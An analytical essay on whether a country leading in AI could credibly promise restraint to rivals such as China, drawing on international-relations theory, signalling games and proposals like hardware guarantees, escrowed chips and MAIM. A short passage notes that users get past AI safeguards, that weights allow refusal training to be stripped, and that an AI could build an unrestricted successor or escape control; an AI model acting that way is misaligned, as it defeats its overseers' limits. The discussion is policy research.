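The evidence that institutions can survive a hegemon's decline is weaker than it once seemed. In the 1980s most American scholars thought US hegemony was ending, so the survival of postwar institutions looked like proof. The American share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975. But the decline then largely leveled off, and Keohane eventually conceded that the title of his book *After Hegemony* had been premature. Britain is a better example, since the monetary system centered on London lasted for decades after Britain's relative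 decline began.

### Ikenberry's bargain

None of this explains why a state strong enough to dictate terms would accept limits on itself. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry tries to explain it in *After Victory* (2000) by looking at the winners of great wars. A state that wins such a war suddenly gains power. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept.

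The last option requires *self-binding*, in which the strong state deliberately limits its own future use of power to reassure weaker ones. The leader gives up some immediate gains, and in return weaker states agree to rules that will keep favoring it for years. They accept because the rules also make the leader less likely to bully or desert them.

Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner's powers are limited and there will be another election. In the earlier bargaining example, an institution that could hold A to its promise of 0.22 would remove B's reason to fight.

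Ikenberry relies on three mechanisms to make the limits real:

- **Voice.** Weaker states get regular access to the leader's decision-making, so they can object before it acts.
- **Institutions that are hard to leave.** Alliances and economic bodies become entangled with each other and with the routines of member governments, which raises the cost of leaving over time.
- **An open political system.** A democracy makes much of its policy in public, so other governments can see what it is planning and try to influence it.

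He also argues that a wider power gap makes the bargain easier. A very strong leader can more easily trade short-term gains for long-term ones, and weaker states have more to fear from it and so more reason to want its commitments. This is a serious argument for the view that a large lead improves the chances of agreement. But it comes with the condition that democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states can, and an agreement with China would have a democracy on only one side.

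### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry tests his argument on three settlements. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to use institutions to restrain the great powers, including itself. A proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended heavily on the personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander.

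The prospects were better in 1919. Most of the Western powers were democracies, President Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans for new institutions, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and that Wilson's stubbornness, poor American diplomacy and conflicts among the allies wrecked it. If so, a single government can waste a favorable balance of power in a year or two.

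In 1945 the United States was stronger than it had been in 1919, and stronger than Britain had been in 1815. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and a security treaty with Japan. Because the gap in power was so large, European governments were eager for commitments that would both restrain the United States and keep it involved.

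The comparison fits Ikenberry's theory, but three cases are too few to separate the possible causes. The leader's advantage was greatest in 1945, when its important partners were also democracies and shared a fear of the Soviet Union, and any of these might explain the result. Ikenberry acknowledges that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to isolate, so he gives considerable weight to what happened after it ended. The Western alliances survived without the Soviet threat, and few states tried to form a coalition against the United States.

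A larger problem with using the 1945 settlement as a model for an offer to China is that the United States bound itself mostly to its friends. Germany and Japan had been enemies, but they joined only after defeat, occupation and reconstruction. Washington made its main rival an offer on atomic energy in 1946, but it failed.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union may have made the United States more generous to its allies. Krasner notes that the United States tolerated the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions, both of which hurt American exporters, in order to keep Europe and Japan on its side. A leader in AI that no longer feared any rival would not have that motive.

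The settlement was not entirely voluntary, either. The United States used its economic leverage to make Britain dismantle the system of trade preferences within its empire. An essay from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, criticizes nostalgic accounts of the period for leaving out its violence and coercion. Ikenberry himself says Washington tried to constrain other states while keeping itself as free as it could.

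He does offer one example of Western institutions reassuring a rival. Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO, he argues, partly because those institutions made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. This suggests limits a leader accepts among its allies can also calm an opponent. But the Soviet Union was then trying to reform itself and join the Western economy, and a confident rival might be much harder to reassure.

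### Can institutions bind a strong state?

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), a review of Ikenberry's book, the political scientist Randall Schweller praised the book's account of how victors behave but rejected the idea of binding institutions. He wrote that an institution cannot be both independent of a strong state and able to bind it. If the strong state controls the institution, the rules restrain only the weak, and if it does not, the institution cannot stop it. The limits would then fail when the leader saw a large gain in breaking the rules, which is when the weaker side would most need them.

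Schweller argued instead that Western allies were calm because they trusted American intentions and so did not need protection from American power. On this reading, the institutions were a result of trust, and similar ones could not create it between Washington and Beijing, where it is missing.

The dispute continued in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters among Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Randall Schweller. Jervis agreed that institutions rarely stop a great power at the moment of decision, but argued that they have an effect earlier, by creating habits and supporters inside governments and by influencing which weapons exist when a crisis comes. Germany has no nuclear weapons today partly because NATO had long met West Germany's needs for security and status. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if it kept governments from starting dangerous military projects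 that they would later be reluctant to abandon.

These effects build up over many years, however, and proponents of a lead expect AI to transform the balance of power much faster. Jervis also conceded that the United States was powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence, which he thought helped make Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry. Schweller did not think institutions were restraining the United States, because since the Cold War it had expanded NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

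The third correspondent, Henry Nau, put more weight on what kind of states were involved. Mature democracies share standards for when a government may use force, so they find each other's armies less alarming. Nau observed that institutions between the United States and the Soviet Union, which shared no such standards, were generally weak. Institutions between the United States and China would presumably be weak for the same reason.

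### Conflict under one dominant power

The years after the Soviet collapse are a test of how a state behaves when no other can match it. According to Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the country's time at war.

Monteiro distinguishes states that can deter the dominant power, including all other nuclear states, from those that cannot. A weak state at odds with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it. It may try to arm itself or to change the situation by force, and the dominant power may attack. China has been safe from this because it has nuclear weapons. If AI made those weapons useless, as Aschenbrenner expects, China would join the group that a dominant power has most often fought.

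Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), argues that a state can stay dominant for a long time in a nuclear world because challenging it would be so dangerous. But it has to let rising powers grow economically, because trying to hold them back gives them a reason to turn more of their wealth into military strength. He recommends that the United States defend the existing balance of power and make room for other economies, even if one of them might overtake its own. American controls on chips are hard to reconcile with this advice if China regards AI as essential to its growth.

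### Would a decisive lead leave any reason for restraint?

In Ikenberry's account, a leading state restrains itself because it needs other states' cooperation and expects its advantage to shrink. Forcing others to obey drains its resources, and it needs less force when they consider the order legitimate. In a passage that Nau quotes, Ikenberry describes the leader as "sitting on a declining power base", which gives it a reason to secure favorable rules while it still can.

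Both reasons for restraint would probably still apply if the United States had a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would still depend on foreign suppliers and customers, and it would need Beijing's consent to slow AI development inside China. It would also have to consider that China might later move ahead, in which case rules that limited both countries would protect the United States.

A government that believed it had a decisive strategic advantage would not expect a decline that it needed to insure against. It would also need less cooperation. Patell and Guest warn that such a state might "outgrow the international system entirely", or care less about how other countries treated it. They think some need for cooperation would remain, because a state that ruled as a tyrant would lose the benefits of prospering among willing partners. But they think this loss alone is probably too small to make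 the state's promises believable.

The front-runner's beliefs about its future matter as much as the facts. American scholars in the 1970s and 1980s expected American power to decline, which mostly did not happen, and a government that shared their mistake would have had good reason to restrain itself. A front-runner in AI might instead wrongly think its advantage was permanent and refuse limits that it would later wish both sides had accepted.

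The 1945 settlement cannot show what happens when a lead is decisive, because the United States was far ahead but still had a great deal to fear. Its economy in 1950 was about three times the size of the Soviet one, but Monteiro points out that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. In those conditions, Ikenberry may be right that a wider gap makes a leader better able to offer a lasting bargain. As the gap approaches a decisive advantage, the leader can offer more but has less reason to offer anything. Ikenberry's logic, like the bargaining models, implies that the leader should make its concessions early, while it still expects to need limits that bind both sides.

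## Whether a state ahead in AI could bind itself

If a front-runner should make its concessions early, they must still hold once it is stronger. In February 2026, Patell and Guest looked for such concessions by asking whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI made such threats easy. They call such a threat *trampling*, and a strategy of convincingly ruling it out *restraint*.

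Restraint in this sense requires less than most of the deals under discussion. It resembles the guarantee of noninterference in Aschenbrenner's offer, without the shared benefits. The United States could keep its promise and still outgrow China, outspend it on weapons and refuse to sell it chips.

The argument for restraint is that it would serve American interests. A preventive war with China would do the United States great harm even if it won, so giving up the ability to overpower China could be worthwhile. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

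American companies build the AI systems, but the promise would have to come from the government, which controls the military. Patell and Guest suspect that rivals see little difference between the companies and the government. They cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

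### Why an ordinary promise would be too weak

Governments usually back a promise with something they would lose by breaking it, such as money, votes or a good reputation. Two problems make this harder when the promise is about a decisive strategic advantage.

One difficulty is the *power shift problem*. The penalty has to still matter to the United States later, when it might be far richer and less dependent on others. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial after an AI-driven boom. Powell's model centers on the same difficulty.

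The other is the *type shift problem*. Models of signaling usually give each state a fixed "type", meaning here how much it would want to use overwhelming power against its rivals. But governments change, and so do the aims of people who stay in office. A rival might also expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance came within reach, since there is no record of how officials behave with that much power. The United States elects a president every four years, so a promise meant to last through a long transition would probably have to be kept by someone who had not made it.

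### What different penalties can do

A *costly signal* is an action whose cost reveals intentions or changes incentives. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's scheme, which sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
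| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it avoids the cost | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost | A deposit that a third party returns |

A small game in the paper's appendices shows why the third column matters most. The front-runner, A, is either restrained or aggressive, and the weaker side, B, cannot tell which. A chooses whether to send a signal, and then B attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

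Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, which B will start unless it sees the signal. If B waits and A tramples it, B loses 100. An aggressive A gains 60 from this, while a restrained A gains nothing. If B waits and A leaves it alone, both get 0.

Suppose sending the signal lowers A's payoff by 30, whatever A does later. If A is aggressive, it can send the signal, wait and then trample B, for a payoff of 60 − 30 = 30. War would give it −20, so it sends the signal. If A is restrained, sending the signal leaves it with −30, which is worse than war.

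An aggressive A would give up as much as 80 to keep B from attacking, because it would avoid a loss of 20 and later gain 60. A restrained A would give up at most 20. If sending the signal means giving up less than 20, both will send it and B will learn nothing. Any loss large enough to deter an aggressive A from sending the signal would also deter a restrained one.

A sunk cost also doesn't change what A wants to do later. After it has given up the 30, an aggressive A still gains 60 by trampling. Installment costs don't change this either, because A bears them whatever it does.

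Now suppose A loses the money only if it tramples B. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive A still gains 30 by breaking its promise, so it does. With a penalty of 70, trampling B would leave it with −10, so it keeps the promise and gets 0. B then does not need to know whether A's government is restrained or aggressive, because either kind would leave B alone.

Tying hands and reducible costs can both work like this if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling. Reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they thought they had benefited, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant United States. A deposit does not depend on anyone's disapproval, but in the model A also loses it if B attacks anyway, which might make a real government reluctant to hand one over.

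A penalty could reveal A's kind of government only in the unusual case where an aggressive A preferred an early war to holding an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it feared that B would catch up. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be at least 80 and the feared loss at least 20.

In the same game, the prospect of a change of government in A can lead B to attack. Suppose B is sure that A's current leaders are restrained but thinks aggressive ones might replace them before A gains its advantage. B loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it waits and aggressive leaders take over, so it waits only if the chance of that change is 20 percent or less. A penalty of 70 would remove this worry if the new leaders also valued trampling at 60, but not if they valued it at 90.

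### Rules built into AI systems and chips

A *foreclosure guarantee* removes the option of trampling altogether. In principle, this would solve both problems, because a future government would be unable to trample even if it wanted to.

Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty, both in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. An AI system that reliably followed such a rule would refuse to help design a weapon meant to threaten another state's survival.

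Developers do not know how to make a system follow a rule so reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply remove its training to refuse requests. China would therefore have to check that the American military was using the models it had inspected and that nobody had altered them. It would also need to know that the United States had no secret models, which might require tracking much of the country's computing power.

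A company's rules may not bind its government, either. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed partly over the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. A Chinese official who followed the dispute might doubt that a developer's limits would survive a serious disagreement with Washington.

Limits built into AI chips would be harder to remove. Engineers have proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, mechanisms on the chips that could enforce agreed restrictions on the systems the chips run. In 2025 the designers estimated that the technology might still need several years of development. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that technical solutions can help countries cooperate. These chips would be a good example if they worked.

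Even an AI system perfectly restricted from designing weapons could make discoveries in physics or biology that people later turned into weapons without its help. It could also help build a successor without that restriction. Developers might try to make each generation refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but then they could lose the ability to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

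### Laws, officials and diplomacy

The United States could change its laws much sooner than it could change its chips. A president can now begin a limited military operation without asking Congress first, but must report it within 48 hours and can continue it for up to 60 days. Past administrations have interpreted even these limits loosely. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya were not the kind of "hostilities" the 60-day limit covers.

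Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. The requirement would have to be worded carefully to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also have to tighten the rules for covert action, because a president can sometimes keep the full congressional intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

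China could read these laws and watch the votes, but it could not observe the secret programs where the most threatening weapons would be. The Defense Department can already limit some information about such programs to a few members and staff of congressional committees. Ending that practice for AI-derived weapons would help Congress more than it would help China. It might even alarm China by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

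Appointing officials with a record of restraint would give a rival some evidence of a government's present aims, although their successors might be less restrained. Regular diplomacy has the same weakness, because a government can give assurances without being bound by them. But frequent meetings let a rival notice when aims start to change, which a one-time pledge would not.

### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

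Patell and Guest also describe three stronger mechanisms, which they consider far outside current policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure it should.

The United States could place something valuable in escrow with an independent third party and forfeit it if it broke a promise not to attack a rival. If the deposit were money, the United States would eventually want it back, and could break the promise once the money was returned. AI chips might work better, because the United States could keep them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked.

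The deposit would have to be worth more than dominance, but AI could make the United States so rich that it no longer cared about losing it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A dominant United States might also take its deposit back by force. To do so, it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. That would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

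Chips in a warehouse are easier to inspect than a government's intentions. But Anthropic's case for a lead depends mostly on American control of compute, and this plan would put much of that compute under someone else's control.

Active shields would be weapons that could not attack first. They would stay under American control but would fire only after detecting an attack, or would stop working inside another country's territory. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorized launches, but those locks restrain individuals, not the government. A weapon that had to recognize an attack would be easier to fool than one that only had to determine its location. The United States might try to fake an attack so that its own weapons would fire, and its rivals would have reason to hide a real one.

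Under **automatic degradation**, an American first strike would trigger damage to important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm might trigger an automatic penalty, and a larger penalty would make that mistake worse. A human override could guard against this, but the United States might then find a way to use it after a real first strike.

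The table shows how far China could have checked each measure in early 2026.

| Measure | What China would need to verify | Could it do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | All powerful American models obey them, and no secret models exist | It could read published rules but not confirm that every model obeyed them |
| Hardware limits | The chips enforce the limits, and the United States has no large supply of unrestricted chips | No, the hardware was not ready |
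| Laws on war and oversight | Officials obey them, even in secret programs | It could check the laws and public votes, but not the secret programs |
| Chips in escrow | The deposit is large enough, and the host is willing and able to destroy it | Inspectors could count the chips, but the host's willingness would remain uncertain |
| Active shields | They cannot strike first, and the United States has few other weapons that can | No |
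| Automatic degradation | The trigger works, and the United States cannot disable or avoid it | No |

The measures that the United States could adopt soonest are therefore mostly weak. Combining several might still help, because each would make breaking the promise somewhat slower, more expensive or more likely to be exposed.

### Promises to share the benefits

Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope to win rivals over partly by sharing what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three ways to do this: sharing resources, access to AI systems, or profits. A promise to share could make waiting more attractive to the weaker side, if that side believed the benefits would arrive and continue.

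A state that offers others access to its AI models can easily withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. In August, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treated the US government's power to withdraw models as a threat to Britain's critical infrastructure. If researchers in an allied country worry about this, China would probably give little weight to an American promise of access.

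Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a deal in which countries get assured access to the best AI in return for safety and security commitments. It warns that many do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It argues that without trust, assurances matter less than the leverage each side has over the other.

A promise of future profits has a similar weakness, since the United States would control the money when the payments came due. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that commitments to share benefits will be "soft", because hard ones are probably technically infeasible.

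Benefits that the front-runner can withdraw do little to reassure the weaker side, so permanent ones would be more convincing, but they may shrink the front-runner's lead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* points out that benefits begin to look like a share of power if they are valuable enough. It suggests that the United States may need to share military technology or some control over its most advanced models to secure agreements that ordinary benefits could not. In the earlier bargaining example, A likewise kept the peace by sending B enough chips to limit A's own advantage.

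*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared technology mainly as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier of AI. That may be the most realistic use of sharing, because a country without advanced AI has few alternatives and may accept a revocable benefit, whereas China could keep developing its own systems.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote a chapter in the Perry World House collection, thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as both sides behave well and when neither gains much by quitting. Trade that both countries need comes closest to meeting those conditions. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. It therefore already has a way to punish the United States for a broken promise, though that leverage would last only as long as American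 industry needed the minerals.

### Protection that does not depend on a promise

Some of the RAND work on AI and stability relies less on the leading country's promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would make this official doctrine and use new AI capabilities with restraint. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

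Most of the protection in Mazarr's plan comes from resilience. Each country would spread out and defend its data centers, improve its cybersecurity and make sure it could retaliate after any attack. China could then rely on its own forces instead of American goodwill, which would avoid much of the commitment problem. The plan works best if AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. A sudden jump might make China's forces ineffective before it could adapt them.

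Under the plan, the United States would also keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, which is a more modest aim than gaining a decisive lead. If both countries protected their ability to retaliate, neither would have a decisive strategic advantage, so neither would need to promise not to use one.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or slow it down. It would make an attack on the United States less rewarding, but it would not by itself reassure China about its survival.

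Fully protecting American data centers could conflict with reassuring China. Mueller's chapter for Perry World House discusses deliberately leaving them open to attack, so that China could punish the United States for breaking a promise. But leaving them vulnerable would be difficult, because they belong to several private companies and many of them duplicate one another's work.

In a CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean a broader change in foreign policy. They want fewer military commitments and more investment in the American economy. A government following this policy would worry about China's progress in AI only if that progress endangered the security of the United States itself. Lonergan and Jensen do not propose a way to bind a dominant country, but a long period of such restraint could make its later promises more believable.

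That reputation would take time to build. Lonergan and Jensen contrast their approach with the overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of President Trump's second term. Mueller warns that foreign governments tend to notice actions that fit their existing suspicions. He also says that when a country's words and actions conflict, they usually believe the actions.

### When the weaker side is unsure

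Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if China were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it to trample China. They think credible restraint might still be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. But they consider such certainty unrealistic and are more hopeful about cases where China has doubts.

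In the earlier game, those doubts make it easier for A to reassure B. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that A will get it if so, and an 80 percent chance that A would then trample B. The overall risk is 24 percent, which is above the 20 percent that B will tolerate. If A's promises and safeguards lower the chance of trampling to 65 percent, the overall risk falls to 19.5 percent and B waits. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, A would have to lower the chance of trampling to 20 percent.

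These probabilities are illustrative, and the 20 percent threshold would be higher if an attack could lead to nuclear war. If B expected to catch up, a deposit that protected it for a few years might also be enough.

However, China's doubts may not last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that Beijing will follow American AI development closely and argues that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. Chinese beliefs about the danger should therefore be fairly accurate, although influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts about how capable large language models can become. If a decisive American lead were approaching, China would probably see growing evidence of it, and the United States would have to make stronger promises.

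Mueller advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He recognizes that the US government has limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors. Doubts about AI's military potential could make a promise of noninterference believable, but China would have few of them left by the time of the offer Aschenbrenner proposes.

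## What a rival can do before the lead is secure

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would receive an offer only once the United States had clearly won. Until then, China could race harder, copy American systems, sabotage them, attack, or negotiate while it still had something to bargain with. The plan works only if China finds all of these less attractive than waiting.

### Racing and copying

Analysts disagree about how much faster China could go. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares American worries to the mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Vagle argues that people who think a slower American pace would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. Recent news partly supports this view. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, Tencent said in November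 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

A rival can copy the leader's work with less effort than it would take to compete independently. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If so, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead by less than six months. Anthropic wants to stop distillation and theft. If it succeeded, the lead would grow, but China's progress would depend less on America's, so each month of American restraint would give up more of the lead.

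Being able to copy American work also gives China a reason to be patient. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if China can steal the results of an American superintelligence project, the lead will not last, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Tight security could also drive away talented researchers and concentrate the work at a few sites, which would be easier to destroy.

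### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that China "would not sit idle" while the United States tried to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. Satellites could easily spot a large government project in the desert, and an enemy could attack it. China would have reason to act whether it expected the project to succeed or feared that the Americans would lose control of the system they built. American promises of good behavior after victory would not remove the fear of losing control.

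Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did in the Cold War. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Any state that made an all-out bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or physical strikes. If the threat worked, the United States would never get the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner wants it to have when it makes an offer.

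*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. That may be possible while the most advanced systems need many thousands of chips. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr's plan to spread out and defend data centers could therefore weaken MAIM even as it made each country feel safer.

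A rival would also have to decide when to act. If the front-runner improved its systems in small steps, China might never see an obvious moment to strike. In Fearon's model, a series of small concessions likewise never gives the weaker side a reason to fight.

### Preventive war

Sabotage can stop well short of war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways the race for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could lead to a preventive war. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, and think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

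This second finding means that waiting is risky for the weaker side. Once the United States had AGI and China was close to building its own, the United States would be the more likely attacker. An American guarantee of noninterference would therefore be worth much more to China if it covered China's AI program. Aschenbrenner's terms include limits on the spread of dangerous systems, so they might not allow such a guarantee.

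Whether a rival attacks depends largely on what its leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND research found that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who help a government understand what AI could do may therefore also make it more willing to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other so quickly that even a perfect intelligence would rarely win easily. It predicts that preventive conflict is unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share this view.

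Hendrycks and colleagues could be right about sabotage even if Burdette and Demelash are right about war. It is harder to tell whether a limited attack would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a losing state might risk a cyberattack or a conventional strike, expecting the United States to avoid nuclear escalation. They cite a war game about AI races in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The war game is weak evidence because its players did not have to fear real attacks on their own cities.

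The speed of the race could matter too, but experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when no state knows what its rivals can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage sees speed as the problem because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. A close race would also give both sides reasons to hide their progress, so Kreps's combination of speed and openness may be hard to achieve.

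### Can AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

China's strongest reason to attack early is the fear that AI will make its nuclear weapons useless. In his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Fearon doubts this could happen. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons in one attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. China could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, and choose some of its moves at random so that no AI could predict them.

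Fearon suggests that even a perfect missile defense might not protect a country from nuclear attack, because a threatened rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He accepts that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces, and that the arms race to restore them could be costly and dangerous. But he thinks a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up its most vital interests.

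If Fearon is right, China has less reason to strike first and can more safely accept a deal and wait to see whether the United States keeps it. But the United States also has less leverage. It could offer or withhold technology and trade, but not dictate terms on anything China considered vital. The argument for a lead therefore holds only if China fears the lead enough to settle but not enough to attack before the United States gains it.

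Fearon's argument would calm a crisis only if Chinese leaders believed it. Mueller warns in the same collection that decisions about war depend on what leaders expect a technology to do. A government could therefore start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

### The game in The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for racing is self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care most about survival. These assumptions give a state reason to race, but they also give its rivals reason to use force against the state that is winning.

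The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the American project, or still expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. The data centers would make the project hard to hide. If China still expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Winning would bring further dangers. An advantage could be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would also leave little time to learn how to control it. Losing control would be especially dangerous with a system that could defeat any army. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against American democracy.

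Katzke and Futerman represent the choice with the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is for the United States. (Their printed table reverses the two mixed outcomes, but only this order fits their explanation.)

| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best by refraining if the other refrains, and by racing if the other races. This is a *trust dilemma*, unlike the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would want to race whatever the other did.

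With these numbers, the two countries need little trust. Suppose the United States thinks China will refrain with probability q. Refraining is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Refraining is better if q is above 1/9, about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, being the only side to refrain is barely worse than a mutual race, but a government that cares most about survival would surely find it much worse to be at a rival's mercy. If the payoff for refraining alone were −10 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 58 percent sure that China would refrain too. If the payoff for winning alone were 9 instead of 2, with the other numbers as they are in the table, it would need to be 50 percent sure. If the payoff for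 winning alone were above 10, the United States would race whatever China did.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires far more trust than their table does. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

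If going ahead also carried a separate 30 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. The United States would need to be only 63 percent sure of China to refrain. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, one of the main reasons to refrain is much weaker.

Supporters of a race can also reply that neither side could check whether the other was holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for monopoly, but they agree that a voluntary moratorium would fail without verification, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centers, and that inspectors could tell it apart from most civilian AI.

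Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic than Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on inspections they use. Vaynman and Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike, and so closely connected, that thorough inspections would expose a country's secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. Their case would weaken if developers learned to build superintelligence with much less computing power, or by spreading the work across many sites.

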